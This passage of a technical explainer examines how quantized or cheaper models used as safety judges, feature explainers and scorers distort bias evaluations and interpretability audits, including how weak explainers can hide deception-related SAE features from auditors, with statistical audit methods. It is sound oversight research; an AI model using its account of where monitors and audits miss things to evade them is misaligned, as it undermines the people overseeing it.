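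The December revision replaced Qwen3-8B with Google's Gemini and made Claude the main judge. Neither Gemini nor Claude is quantized. Ferrara also changed how the judges treat answers that only repeat the opening of the article. At 2.8 bits, these made up 26% of Qwen's CEB answers, and a judge can mistake the repetition for endorsement. The revised rules count them as neither endorsing nor rebutting the stereotype. In the first version, the endorsement rate measured by Claude rose almost 10 points between 5.2 and 2.8 bits. In the revision, the rate it measured at 2.8 bits is 0.1 points below the rate at full precision. The repeated openings may not account for the whole difference, because the other labelling rules changed too.

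The revision also counts rebuttals, which are answers that challenge or correct the stereotype or decline to continue. Here are the changes on CEB for the most compressed models, in points relative to full precision:

| Model and bits per weight | Rebuttals, Claude | Rebuttals, Gemini | Endorsements, Claude | Endorsements, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 2.8 | −24.8 | −23.0 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
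| Qwen, 2.3 | −53.7 | −43.9 | +0.3 | −7.5 |
| Bonsai (trained from Qwen to run at 1 bit), 1.1 | −28.4 | −28.9 | +20.4 | +17.4 |
| Gemma, 2.2 | −27.6 | −9.8 | +16.9 | +5.0 |

Several conclusions hold with both judges. All four models rebut stereotypes less often, and the 1-bit model endorses them much more often. With 4 or more bits per weight, endorsement rises or falls by less than 3 points when the models answer without reasoning first.

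For Gemma, both judges found a drop in rebuttals, but Claude's estimates of the drop are about three times as large as Gemini's. Ferrara points out that Gemini found fewer rebuttals to begin with, 40.0% at full precision against Claude's 63.4%. That explains only part of the gap, because Gemma lost 44% of its rebuttals according to Claude and 25% according to Gemini.

Human labels can't resolve this, because the 80 labelled answers all came from compressed versions of Qwen. After weighting to represent the full set of answers, the annotator counted 14.8% as endorsements, compared with 14.1% for Claude and 21.2% for Gemini. Both judges counted far too many rebuttals, with Claude at 76% and Gemini at 63%, compared with the annotator's 47%. Claude found almost every real rebuttal but also gave that label to more than half of the other answers. If its error rates were the same on every version,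 its count would show less than half of any real change in rebuttals. Checking whether they were the same would require human labels for answers from the full-precision version.

### When the judge changes between runs

The Gemini judge also disagreed with its own earlier results. Ferrara compared the original CEB estimates with a rerun:

| Change in endorsement, in points | Gemini, original | Gemini, rerun |
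|---|---|---|
| Qwen at 5.2 bits | −0.4 | −7.0 |
| Qwen at 2.8 bits, without repeated openings | +4.3 | −8.0 |
| Bonsai at 1.1 bits | +17.4 | +9.5 |

Claude's estimate for Qwen at 5.2 bits barely changed. The software backend also changed between the runs, so drift in Gemini may not explain the whole difference. All three estimates fell. Each is a difference from the full-precision baseline, so they could have fallen because the rerun counted more endorsements in the full-precision answers.

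An evaluator who uses a commercial model as a judge can't always keep it unchanged. With a compressed open model, the evaluator can save the weights and use the same judge a year later. The saved judge may still be wrong, but its errors on a given set of replies should stay nearly the same.

In both studies, changing the judge changed the size of the large effects but not their sign. The estimates for Qwen2.5-3B in the forced-start test and for Gemma's endorsements differ by a factor of about three between graders, and the rise for the 1-bit model nearly halved between Gemini's two runs. The small rise for Qwen at 2.8 bits became a fall, and a drift of several points can reverse an effect that small.

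This makes pass/fail thresholds especially unreliable. Under one *QuantiBias* rule, a compressed model fails if its endorsement rate rises by at least 3 points and the 95% interval for that increase is above zero. Gemini's estimates moved by 7 to 12 points between runs.

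## Explainer and scorer models in automated interpretability

Explainers and scorers describe what happens inside a chatbot, whereas judges and safety classifiers grade what it writes. A safety researcher might search these descriptions for features that become active when a model deceives someone. A cheaper explainer or scorer can get individual features wrong while hardly changing the average score, much as rounding flips individual verdicts while overall accuracy stays stable.

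### From a feature to a score

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that breaks the model's activity down into features that are easier to interpret. *SAGE* (2025) gives the usual equations:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

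Here *x* is the list of numbers that represents the model's activity at one token, and *f* is a much longer list with the activity of each feature. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and the *W*'s and *b*'s are learned. Training minimizes

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f\rVert_1,$$

where the first term rewards an accurate reconstruction of *x* and the second keeps most features at zero. Each column of *W<sub>d</sub>* is the *decoder direction* of one feature, which is what that feature adds to the reconstruction when it is active.

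An SAE can have millions of features, all initially unlabeled. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used pipeline for labeling them. It would label the invented feature from earlier, which responded to "jimmy the latch" and "get past the alarm", in three steps.

1. The researchers run 10 million tokens of web text through the model and record where the feature is active.
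2. The explainer reads 40 of these passages, each 32 tokens long, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed. It writes "defeating physical security".
3. The scorer reads this description and a set of fresh passages, and predicts which of them activate the feature. Half of them do.

The share of passages that the scorer gets right is the description's *detection* score, and a scorer that guesses would get 0.5. Three other scores are common:

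- *Fuzzing* tests individual tokens. The scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks are in the right place. In "he tried to jimmy the latch", they might surround "jimmy the latch" or "he tried".
- *Simulation* asks the scorer to predict how strongly the feature responds to each token. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activity, so 0 is no better than chance.
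- *Purity* measures whether the feature responds only to what the description says. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, have the scorer rate ordinary passages 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly they express the description, and discard the 1s. They then rank the remaining passages by the feature's real activity.

The purity score is the average precision of that ranking,

$$AP = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\,p_j,$$

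where *p<sub>j</sub>* is the share of the top *j* passages that express the description, and *r<sub>j</sub>* is the share of all such passages that are in the top *j*. If four passages rank yes, no, yes, no, the score is ½ × 1 + ½ × ⅔, or 0.83.

The same description can do well on one of these scores and badly on another. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a feature whose label described verbs that connect a subject to further details, usually in formal or descriptive prose. The label scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the scorer could tell that a marked "is" fitted the description, but only 0.43 on detection, because almost any passage contains such a verb.

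### Where a cheaper model enters

Most of the money goes to the scorer because it has to read many passages for every description. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports that explaining 540 features cost about $5 and scoring them cost $45. Paulo and colleagues estimate that detection scores for 100,000 features cost $588 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and about $5,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

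Cheaper explainers and cheaper scorers cause different errors. Suppose that a scorer reads 20 passages. Ten of them activate the lock-breaking feature, and six of the other ten are about unrelated crimes such as tax fraud. Here are invented scores for a good description and a vague one:

| Description | Strong scorer | Weak scorer |
|---|---|---|
| "defeating physical security" | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| "crime" | 0.70 | 0.75 |

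A weak explainer writes "crime", and the strong scorer gives this description a lower score because it wrongly predicts activity on all six passages about other crimes. The weak scorer can't interpret "jimmy" and misses five of the ten active passages, so it scores the good description too low. It also fails to recognize some of the other crimes, so it scores the vague description too high. The two descriptions end up with the same score, and a researcher who keeps only descriptions scoring above 0.8 would discard both.

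Even a strong scorer may accept "crime" as an explanation of a feature if the passages that don't activate the feature are random web text, since few of them would mention a crime. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest drawing the non-activating passages from those that activate similar features.

### Explainer and scorer size

Paulo and colleagues compared three models in each role, on more than 500 features, and had people describe 100 of them. These are the median scores:

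| Model | As explainer: fuzzing | As explainer: detection | As scorer: fuzzing | As scorer: detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Llama 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| People | 0.75 | 0.74 | – | – |

Random descriptions score 0.51. The 70-billion-parameter model did as well as Claude and people, while the 8-billion-parameter model, Llama 8B, lost 4 to 6 points. It is less clear whether its role as explainer or as scorer caused the loss, because Paulo and colleagues report identical figures for both, including the quartiles. Two separate experiments would be unlikely to match so exactly, so the same run may appear twice.

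A lower median score doesn't always mean a worse scorer. As a scorer, Claude gave slightly lower detection scores than Llama 70B, but its scores varied more, with the middle half between 0.58 and 0.87 rather than 0.63 and 0.85. This wider spread may mean Claude was better at telling good descriptions from bad ones.

Puri and colleagues tested explainers and scorers separately. To compare explainers, they had six models describe 1,000 features from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, and used GPT-4o mini to evaluate every description. Besides purity, they measured *clarity*, which is high if passages written to fit the description activate the feature more strongly than random text does. To compare scorers, they checked how often each model's ratings of passages matched GPT-4o's.

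| Model | Clarity of its descriptions | Purity of its descriptions | Agrees with GPT-4o that a passage does not express the description | Agrees with GPT-4o that it clearly does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.39 | 0.35 | 63.8% | 20.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.51 | 0.61 | 77.4% | 70.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.66 | 82.0% | 85.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 4-bit | 0.54 | 0.70 | 88.7% | 92.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.58 | 0.70 | 93.4% | 79.3% |
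| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.73 | – | – |

The models with 8 billion or more parameters perform similarly as explainers. Increasing the size from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised clarity and purity by 0.04 each, about as much as showing GPT-4o mini 50 example passages instead of 5. The 1-billion-parameter model did much worse, partly because it often failed to answer in the required format.

The scorer columns show a larger problem. Puri and colleagues consider the 3-billion-parameter model still usable for clear cases, but most passages do not express the description at all, so even a modest error rate on those produces many mistakes. GPT-4o put 243,233 passages in that group and only 19,716 in the group that clearly expressed the description. The 8-billion-parameter model rated 18% of the first group higher, or about 44,000 passages. Some of these ratings were only partial and would drop out of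 the purity score, but if half were top ratings, they would outnumber all the passages GPT-4o rated that highly. When such passages also activate the feature strongly, they raise the purity score, and a wrong description can pass.

GPT-4o is the reference judge, so a disagreement with it is not always an error. The comparison shows that a 4-bit model can perform about as well as GPT-4o mini. It doesn't show how much rounding reduced performance, because the 70-billion-parameter model ran only at 4 bits.

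### Small explainers trained for the task

A small model can do better if developers train it to explain features. In 2024, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the descriptions with the highest simulation scores, and it outperformed GPT-4o mini. However, Puri and colleagues evaluated its descriptions and found that many had low purity. The 10% of descriptions with the best simulation scores were barely better than average on clarity and worse than average on purity. The explainer had learned what the training score rewarded, much as a distilled judge copies its teacher's habits.

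*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained five explainers, with 8 or 70 billion parameters, to describe features of Llama 3.1 8B. They learned to describe features that were not in the training data. The paper attributes this ability to "privileged access", a model's advantage in explaining features of its own internals. If that is right, the best explainer for a small model may be a copy of that model, and quantizing the copy might make it a worse explainer by changing the internals it relies on. The training descriptions came from Neuronpedia, a public library of machine-written labels. In Puri and colleagues' tests, Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope had an average purity of 0.60, lower than the 3-billion-parameter model's in the table, so an explainer trained on labels like these will learn some wrong ones.

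*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) generates feature descriptions without example passages. It inserts a feature's decoder direction into a language model's activations and fine-tunes the later layers to describe the feature. The trained model can describe features it wasn't trained on, including those from other SAEs, and a small adapter extends it to other language models. The explainer no longer needs a collection of passages, so its descriptions don't depend on which passages it saw. Calculating a detection score for a description still requires collecting passages and running a scorer.

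### Replacing one explainer with another

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much a feature's score depends on the choice of explainer. They used SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and aimed for about 250 features in each experiment. Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini each described the same features from the same passages, and Gemini Flash scored all the descriptions. In separate experiments, they kept the explainer and changed the text corpus, drew new example passages at random, or paraphrased the descriptions.

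Their main statistic is the *intraclass correlation* (ICC),

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}.$$

The first variance describes how much features differ from one another, and the second how much one feature's score moves when the condition changes. If features differ with a standard deviation of 0.10 and a new explainer moves each score with a standard deviation of 0.05, the ICC is 0.0100/0.0125, or 0.80. If the new explainer moves scores by as much as features differ, the ICC is 0.50. van der Ben and colleagues treat values above 0.75 as good and values below 0.50 as poor. In the table, the first number in each cell is for Pythia and the second for Apertus:

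| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text corpus | 0.028, 0.155 | 0.151, 0.414 | 0.076, 0.018 | 0.122, 0.110 |
| Random draw of passages | −0.021, −0.049 | 0.178, 0.071 | 0.349, 0.162 | −0.010, −0.078 |
| Explainer | 0.568, 0.435 | 0.747, 0.846 | 0.295, 0.129 | 0.480, 0.289 |
| Wording of the description | 0.860, 0.930 | 0.824, 0.926 | 0.240, 0.267 | 0.650, 0.849 |

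For simulation, detection and purity, changing the explainer matters less than changing the corpus or the draw. Detection is the most stable. Its scores have a standard deviation of only about 0.05 across features, so these ICCs imply that a new explainer typically moved a feature's score by 0.03 to 0.04.

Some of the disagreement between corpora is legitimate, because a feature that responds to legal text may have little to respond to in computer code. But van der Ben and colleagues found poor agreement even between the Pile and C4, both general collections of web text.

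Fuzzing scores look unreliable under every change, even a paraphrase. This seems to contradict Paulo and colleagues, who found that fuzzing matched human ratings of descriptions better than any other score, with a rank correlation of 0.69. The results may differ because fuzzing worked less well in the explainer experiment, where scores averaged only 0.52 to 0.56, barely above chance, compared with a median of 0.76 in the earlier study. If nearly all features score close to chance, the differences between them are mostly noise, and the ICC will be low whatever the explainer does.

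The near-zero ICCs for simulation and purity under random draws may overstate the effect of chance. The average simulation scores in five draws on Pythia were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12. An average over more than 200 features should hardly change between draws if each feature's passages are drawn independently. The five averages on Apertus follow almost the same pattern, at 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13. The draws therefore probably differed in some systematic way, for example by picking passages of the same rank for every feature. A shift shared by all features lowers this ICC without changing how the features rank.

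None of this directly measures the effect of compression. Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini are both small commercial models with similar abilities. A 4-bit copy of an explainer would probably write descriptions closer to the original's than another developer's model does, and so have a higher ICC, but that is a guess.

### Stable averages and reshuffled features

On Pythia, the average detection score was 0.643 with Gemini Flash as the explainer and 0.637 with GPT-4o-mini. The features with the highest scores were mostly different, so the similar averages do not show that the two explainers are interchangeable.

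van der Ben and colleagues measure this with the Jaccard index, the number of features that appear in both top-*k* lists divided by the number that appear in either. They then divide by the value expected by chance,

$$J_{\text{chance}} = \frac{k}{2N-k},$$

for *N* features, and call the result the *lift*. Converted back into numbers of features, the published lifts show how many of the top ten the two explainers had in common:

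| | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Apertus-8B | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

By chance alone, about half a feature would stay in the top ten on average. Detection has the highest ICC in this comparison but kept only one of its top ten features on Pythia. One reason is that each detection score is based on yes-or-no answers for at most 20 passages, so scores move in steps of about 0.05 and many features tie. Some of the reshuffling therefore comes from arbitrary tie-breaking, and using more passages would reduce it.

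For one Pythia feature, five random draws led to nearly identical descriptions, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, so comparing the wording would not reveal the problem. The detection score stayed at 0.65 for all five.

The top features changed more when the passages changed than when the explainer did. For simulation, the top-ten lists from different random draws overlapped no more than expected by chance on either model. Lift depends only on the order of the features, so a shift shared by all features cannot explain this result.

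### A stability check

van der Ben and colleagues propose a check that researchers can run before they interpret scores. They repeat the evaluation several times and change only one thing, by default the random draw, because new draws are cheap and often cause the most instability. The check has two thresholds:

- The ICC should be at least 0.5. Below that, the scores are unreliable.
- The lift for the top features should be at least 2. Near 1, the selection of top features is close to a lottery.

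An evaluator can apply the same check to a compressed explainer by running the 16-bit and 4-bit versions on the same passages and rating both sets of descriptions with the same scorer. To test a compressed scorer, the evaluator would have both versions score the same descriptions.

The second threshold is too lenient for anyone who wants to use the top features. With about 250 features, two top-ten lists that share a single feature have a lift of 2.6. Detection on Pythia therefore passes both parts of the check even though changing the explainer replaces nine of its top ten features. A researcher who plans to study ten particular features should check how many features the lists share.

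Passing the check also doesn't show that the descriptions are right, because a scorer can make the same mistake repeatedly. Van der Ben and colleagues used one scorer throughout, and their reporting checklist includes the name and version of the explainer but not of the scorer. A study with compressed models should report the name, version and numerical precision of both the explainer and the scorer.

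### Quantized explainers

None of these studies compares 16-bit and 4-bit versions of the same explainer, so none isolates the effect of quantization. Paulo and colleagues used a 4-bit Llama 70B as both explainer and scorer in many of their experiments, also without a 16-bit run for comparison. Those experiments tested choices such as how many passages to show the explainer and whether it should reason first. The results could differ with the 16-bit model, although nothing suggests that they do.

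The closest evidence concerns models that explain their own answers. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) quantized six Llama and Qwen models (7 to 72 billion parameters) to 4 and 8 bits. The models justified their answers in words or edited the input just enough to change their answer. Quantization lowered the quality of these explanations by up to 4.4% and their faithfulness, meaning how well they reflect the model's actual reasoning, by up to 3.9%. The effect was uneven, and for Qwen2.5-32B on one dataset, one 4-bit method made the explanations more similar to human ones than the full-precision model's were, while another made them much less similar.

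These percentages do not apply to interpretability, because there the explainer describes a pattern in passages from a model that stays the same. When a quantized model explains itself, both the answer and the explanation can change.

In the more relevant result, 48 people rated the quantized models' explanations up to 8.5% lower for coherence and trustworthiness, but a language model acting as judge largely missed this. Its ratings correlated weakly or even negatively with the human ratings. A scorer could also miss a decline in the quality of feature descriptions, but it has one advantage over that judge because the pipeline compares its predictions with the feature's real activity. The score should therefore fall if a description becomes too vague to predict anything, but it might not fall if the description only becomes harder for people to understand.

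### Averages and single labels in safety work

Some uses of interpretability scores depend only on averages. Paulo and colleagues found a median fuzzing score of 0.76 for features from a large SAE and 0.62 at best for neurons in the same model. That 14-point gap is more than twice the 6-point difference between Llama 8B and Llama 70B, so it would probably remain with a smaller explainer and scorer, as long as the same two models were used for both features and neurons.

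Comparisons between SAEs are more fragile because the differences are smaller. In the experiments by van der Ben and colleagues, three SAE designs for Pythia had average detection scores of 0.657, 0.658 and 0.678. Such a ranking could easily reverse if one laboratory used a weaker scorer than another.

A weak explainer can also introduce more error for some SAEs than for others. Puri and colleagues found that the purity of their descriptions fell from 0.69 for an SAE with about 16,000 features to 0.66 for one with 65,000. They suggest that larger SAEs split concepts more finely, which makes each concept harder to describe. A weak explainer may have the most trouble with these fine distinctions and so make large SAEs look worse than they are. Paulo and colleagues found the opposite trend, with median fuzzing scores of 0.73 for 16,000 features and 0.76 for 131,000. The two studies used different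 Gemma models, explainers and scores, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear.

Other uses depend on individual labels. An auditor may search the descriptions for signs of deception and inspect the matching features, and a developer may suppress a feature or use it as an alarm because of its label. Suppose an SAE has 10,000 features, 20 of which respond to deception. A good explainer describes 18 of these recognizably. A cheaper one describes only 12 of those 18 recognizably and labels the other six "conversations between people". If each of those six descriptions scores 0.2 lower, the average over all 10,000 features falls by only 0.00012. That drop is too small to notice in a check of averages, but the auditor would miss a third of the deception features that the good explainer's descriptions would have revealed.

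A feature's label can mislead even when it scores well. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, point out that a feature labeled "harmful requests" may respond to only some harmful requests. To test for this, they had GPT-4.1-mini write new passages similar to those that activate a feature, then counted how many of the new passages also activated it. Of 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 responded to half of the new passages or fewer, including 23 that responded to a fifth or fewer. A developer who used one of those 23 features for monitoring would miss most of the text its label describes.

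Model size mattered here too. GPT-4.1-mini wrote passages about as good as GPT-4.1's, but the even smaller GPT-4.1-nano struggled. Tian and colleagues also found that adding an automated description of the feature to the prompt made the new passages less likely to activate it, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

The choice of features to inspect can be unstable before any explainer is involved. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked features by how much a model's predictions worsened when they removed each one. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second SAE trained on the same data, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. They traced this to a single direction that accounts for most of the variation in the model's activity and that each SAE rebuilds from different features.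 In the affected models, training the SAE without that direction raised the share of top features with a match to between 73% and 99.5%. A better explainer might have described the original features more accurately, but they would still have depended on the training run.

An auditor who has used a cheap explainer can have a stronger model describe the matching features again, which removes false matches at little cost. This does not recover features whose first description never mentioned deception, and a random sample is unlikely to include them either. If the search missed 8 of the 20 relevant features, a sample of 500 from the remaining 9,988 would probably contain none of them. The auditor could instead run examples of deception through the model being audited and list the features that become active, which doesn't depend on the descriptions.

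## Detecting and correcting bias from a compressed grader

An evaluator can learn most of what compression does to a judge without any human labels, by having the compressed judge and the reference judge grade the same replies. Such a paired audit has six steps:

1. The evaluator saves a set of replies and doesn't change them again.
2. Both judges grade every saved reply, with the same instructions and the same output format.
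3. The evaluator counts the flips from "safe" to "unsafe" and from "unsafe" to "safe", and counts missing or garbled verdicts separately.
4. A statistical test checks whether the flips lean one way by more than chance would explain.
5. The reference judge grades the replies a second time, which shows how many verdicts change without any compression.
6. The evaluator repeats the counts for each chatbot, language and type of harm.

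People then label some of the replies, because the audit shows where the judges differ but not which of them is right.

### Testing the direction of the flips

The usual test for step 4 is McNemar's, which ignores every verdict that stayed the same. Let *b* be the number of flips in one direction and *c* the number in the other. If compression favours neither direction, each flip is like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one is then

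$$p = 2\sum_{k=\max(b,c)}^{b+c}\binom{b+c}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c},$$

with any result above 1 counted as 1. When there are many flips, a good shortcut is

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}},$$

which is significant at the usual 5% level if it lies beyond ±1.96.

Two of the reward models that Shewale and colleagues rounded to NF4 illustrate the test. For Llama-3.2-1B, 60 verdicts became wrong and 59 became right, so *z* is 1/10.9, or 0.09, and *p* is 1.00. For Qwen3-0.6B, the counts were 133 and 71, so *z* is 62/14.3, or 4.3, and *p* is about 0.00002. Because *b* and *c* count verdicts that became wrong or right here, this is a test for a change in accuracy. If they counted flips between "safe" and "unsafe" instead, it would be a test for a change in the reported rate of harm.

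The evaluator should also report the size of the change. Over *n* replies, the change and its 95% interval are

$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

With 2,985 pairs, Qwen3-0.6B lost between 1.1 and 3.0 points of accuracy. The change for Llama-3.2-1B was within about 0.75 points of zero.

McNemar's test assumes that flips are independent, which is often false in safety tests. If an attack makes 50 attempts at one request, the replies resemble one another, and a judge that flips on one may flip on many. In Shewale and colleagues' study of persuasive mathematics solutions, the flips were not independent because four reward models graded the same problems. McNemar's test gave a *p* below 10<sup>−10</sup> for the 146 to 54 split, which overstated the evidence, so they computed their interval by resampling whole problems. An evaluator with many attempts per request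 can resample whole requests in the same way.

### Flips without compression

Even an unmodified judge can change its verdicts between runs. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini flips 8% of its verdicts at temperature 1, a setting that makes a model choose its words partly at random. If a compressed judge disagreed with a reference judge with that flip rate on 8% of replies, this randomness alone might explain the disagreement.

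Commercial models often retain some of this randomness at temperature 0, even though that setting should remove it. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had seven judges regrade the same scientific claims at temperature 0, and between 41% and 100% of the grades stayed the same. The judges gave scores on a scale, and many of the changes would have been too small to flip a yes-or-no verdict.

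A judge on the evaluator's own computer may have the opposite problem, because a repeat run can reproduce every verdict exactly. This shows that the software is stable, but not how easily a tiny disturbance would flip a borderline verdict. Kaya ran into this problem with chatbots in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, where repeated runs of two 16-bit models gave identical text. Kaya therefore used 8-bit copies as the control, which changed many labels but hardly changed the overall rate.

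A paired audit can also use an 8-bit copy of the judge for comparison. Suppose the 8-bit copy flips 3% of the original judge's verdicts, evenly in both directions, and the 4-bit copy flips 4%, nearly all to "safe". The two copies flip a similar share of verdicts, but only the 4-bit copy biases the reported rate.

### Flips that cancel only in total

A split of 60 to 59 can hide large biases that happen to be opposite. Here is an invented breakdown for two chatbots, C and D:

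| | Safe to unsafe | Unsafe to safe | Change in reported harm | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (1,500 replies) | 45 | 15 | +2.0 points | 0.0001 |
| D (1,485 replies) | 15 | 44 | −2.0 points | 0.0002 |
| Both | 60 | 59 | 0.0 points | 1.00 |

The compressed judge has changed the measured gap between the chatbots by 4 points, and the pooled test can't detect this change. The same can happen between languages or types of harm.

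If an evaluator tests 20 groups and compression has no effect on any of them, about one will still look significant at the 5% level. Holm's method, which Kaya used, guards against these false alarms by requiring the smallest *p* to be below 0.05/20, the next smallest below 0.05/19, and so on until one fails. Choosing the groups before looking at the verdicts also helps.

### When two judges are interchangeable

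A *p* of 1.00 from McNemar's test does not show that two judges are interchangeable. An audit of 200 replies with four flips in each direction gives 1.00, but its 90% interval for the change in the rate runs from −2.3 to +2.3 points. The audit with 60 and 59 flips among 2,985 pairs also gives 1.00, but its interval is about ±0.6 points around the estimate, so only this larger audit rules out a change of 2 points.

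An equivalence test requires the evaluator to show that any difference between the judges is smaller than a tolerance stated in advance. The judges count as equivalent only if the whole 90% interval for the difference lies within that tolerance. The interval is 90% because the test combines two one-sided tests at 5%, one for a rise and one for a fall. Shewale and colleagues call the accuracy differences in their own best-of-64 results unresolved, and say that a claim of equivalence would need a paired test and a tolerance that the application justifies.

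The tolerance has to suit the decision. Kaya's limit of 5 points is reasonable for detecting large shifts in refusal, but it would be useless for comparing chatbots A and B from the earlier example, whose true rates of harm are only 2 points apart.

Tight tolerances are expensive. If two judges report the same rate on average but disagree on a share *c* of verdicts, an audit has an 80% chance of confirming equivalence within a tolerance δ when the number of replies is about

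$$n \approx \frac{8.6\,c}{\delta^2}.$$

| Tolerance | Replies needed at 4% churn | Replies needed at 12% churn |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 140 | 410 |
| 2 points | 860 | 2,600 |
| 1 point | 3,400 | 10,300 |
| 0.5 points | 13,700 | 41,100 |

So churn makes equivalence harder to prove even when the flips cancel. The figures are for one chatbot's rate. To show that the gap between two chatbots is stable within the same tolerance, the evaluator needs about twice as many replies from each. None of these replies needs a human label, so the main requirement is computing time.

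A compressed judge can have rates equivalent to the original's and still give different verdicts on individual replies. A developer who uses the judge to block single replies should also set a limit on churn, the share of verdicts that change after compression.

### How well a small audit predicts churn

Shewale and colleagues tested how well an audit of 200 or 500 problems predicts churn on replies outside the audit. The simplest prediction is the flip rate in the audit itself. They compared it with two predictions based on the 16-bit margins: the noise formula Φ(−|*m*|/σ), and a logistic curve fitted to the flips in the audit. The table gives the average error in percentage points with 200 problems:

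| Audit data | Predicted data | Measured flip rate | Noise formula | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | RewardBench | 0.99 | 2.35 | 0.96 |
| Persuasive mathematics | Persuasive mathematics | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| RewardBench | Persuasive mathematics | 3.61 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Persuasive mathematics | RewardBench | 3.60 | 1.06 | 2.28 |

On similar data, the error from counting flips is about as small as random sampling allows. Churn on RewardBench averages 4.4%. If that were the true rate, random sampling alone would put an estimate from 200 problems off by about 1.2 points on average. Auditing 500 problems reduced the error on RewardBench to 0.73 points.

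A flip rate measured on one dataset was off by 3.6 points when applied to different data, an error nearly as large as the churn. Using the whole source dataset only reduced the error to 3.4 points. The rate can't transfer because it reflects how many close calls the source dataset contains. The margin-based predictions adjust for this and were much more accurate.

That advantage has limited practical use because the predictions require 16-bit margins on the new data. An evaluator who has already run the 16-bit judge there can also run the compressed one and count the flips directly. The results also come from reward models, and the noise formula did worse for language models acting as judges.

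A small audit gives even less information about the direction of flips than about their rate. If 8 of 200 verdicts flip, the 95% interval for churn is roughly 2% to 8%. McNemar's test is significant only if all eight flips go the same way, since a 7-to-1 split gives a *p* of 0.07.

### Choosing replies for people to label

Human labels are most informative where the two judges disagree, because on a yes-or-no question exactly one of them must be wrong. But labelling only the disagreements would miss the errors both judges make. Kaya's design avoids this by labelling all the disagreements and a weighted sample of the rest.

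Here is the same design for two judges and 2,000 replies, with invented numbers:

| Reference judge | Compressed judge | Replies | Labelled | Harmful among labelled | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 180 | 60 | 57 | 171 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 50 | 50 | 35 | 35 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 30 | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Safe | Safe | 1,740 | 174 | 3 | 30 |

People read 314 replies instead of 2,000. The estimated number of harmful replies is 251. The reference judge flagged 206 of them, a sensitivity of 82%, and the compressed judge flagged 186, or 74%.

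The last row is the main source of uncertainty because each harmful reply found there represents ten. Finding three among 174 labeled replies is consistent with about 6 to 88 shared misses, so the compressed judge's sensitivity could be between 60% and 82%.

However, the comparison between the judges doesn't depend on how many harmful replies both missed. The compressed judge caught 186 harmful replies for every 206 that the reference caught, or 90% as many. An evaluator who only wants to know how much worse the compressed judge is can therefore spend most of the labels on replies that at least one judge flagged. Estimating the compressed judge's actual sensitivity also requires reading many replies that both judges passed.

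Even a simple random sample of harmful replies gives only a rough figure. With *m* confirmed harmful replies, the 95% margin of error for sensitivity is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Se}(1-\mathrm{Se})}{m}}.$$

If the sensitivity is 0.75, 100 harmful replies give ±8.5 points, 400 give ±4.2, and 1,000 give ±2.7.

### A statistical model of grader effects

Splitting an audit by chatbot, language and type of harm soon leaves too few replies in each group. A regression can estimate all the effects together. Dubois and colleagues developed theirs mainly for scores from 1 to 10, but a simple version for yes-or-no verdicts shows the idea:

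$$\log\frac{P(\text{unsafe})}{P(\text{safe})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 C + \beta_2 A + \beta_3\,C A.$$

Here *C* is 1 for a verdict from the compressed judge and 0 for one from the reference. *A* is 1 for a reply from chatbot A and 0 for one from B. β<sub>1</sub> measures how much stricter or more lenient the compressed judge is than the reference on B's replies, and β<sub>3</sub> measures how much that difference changes for A's replies.

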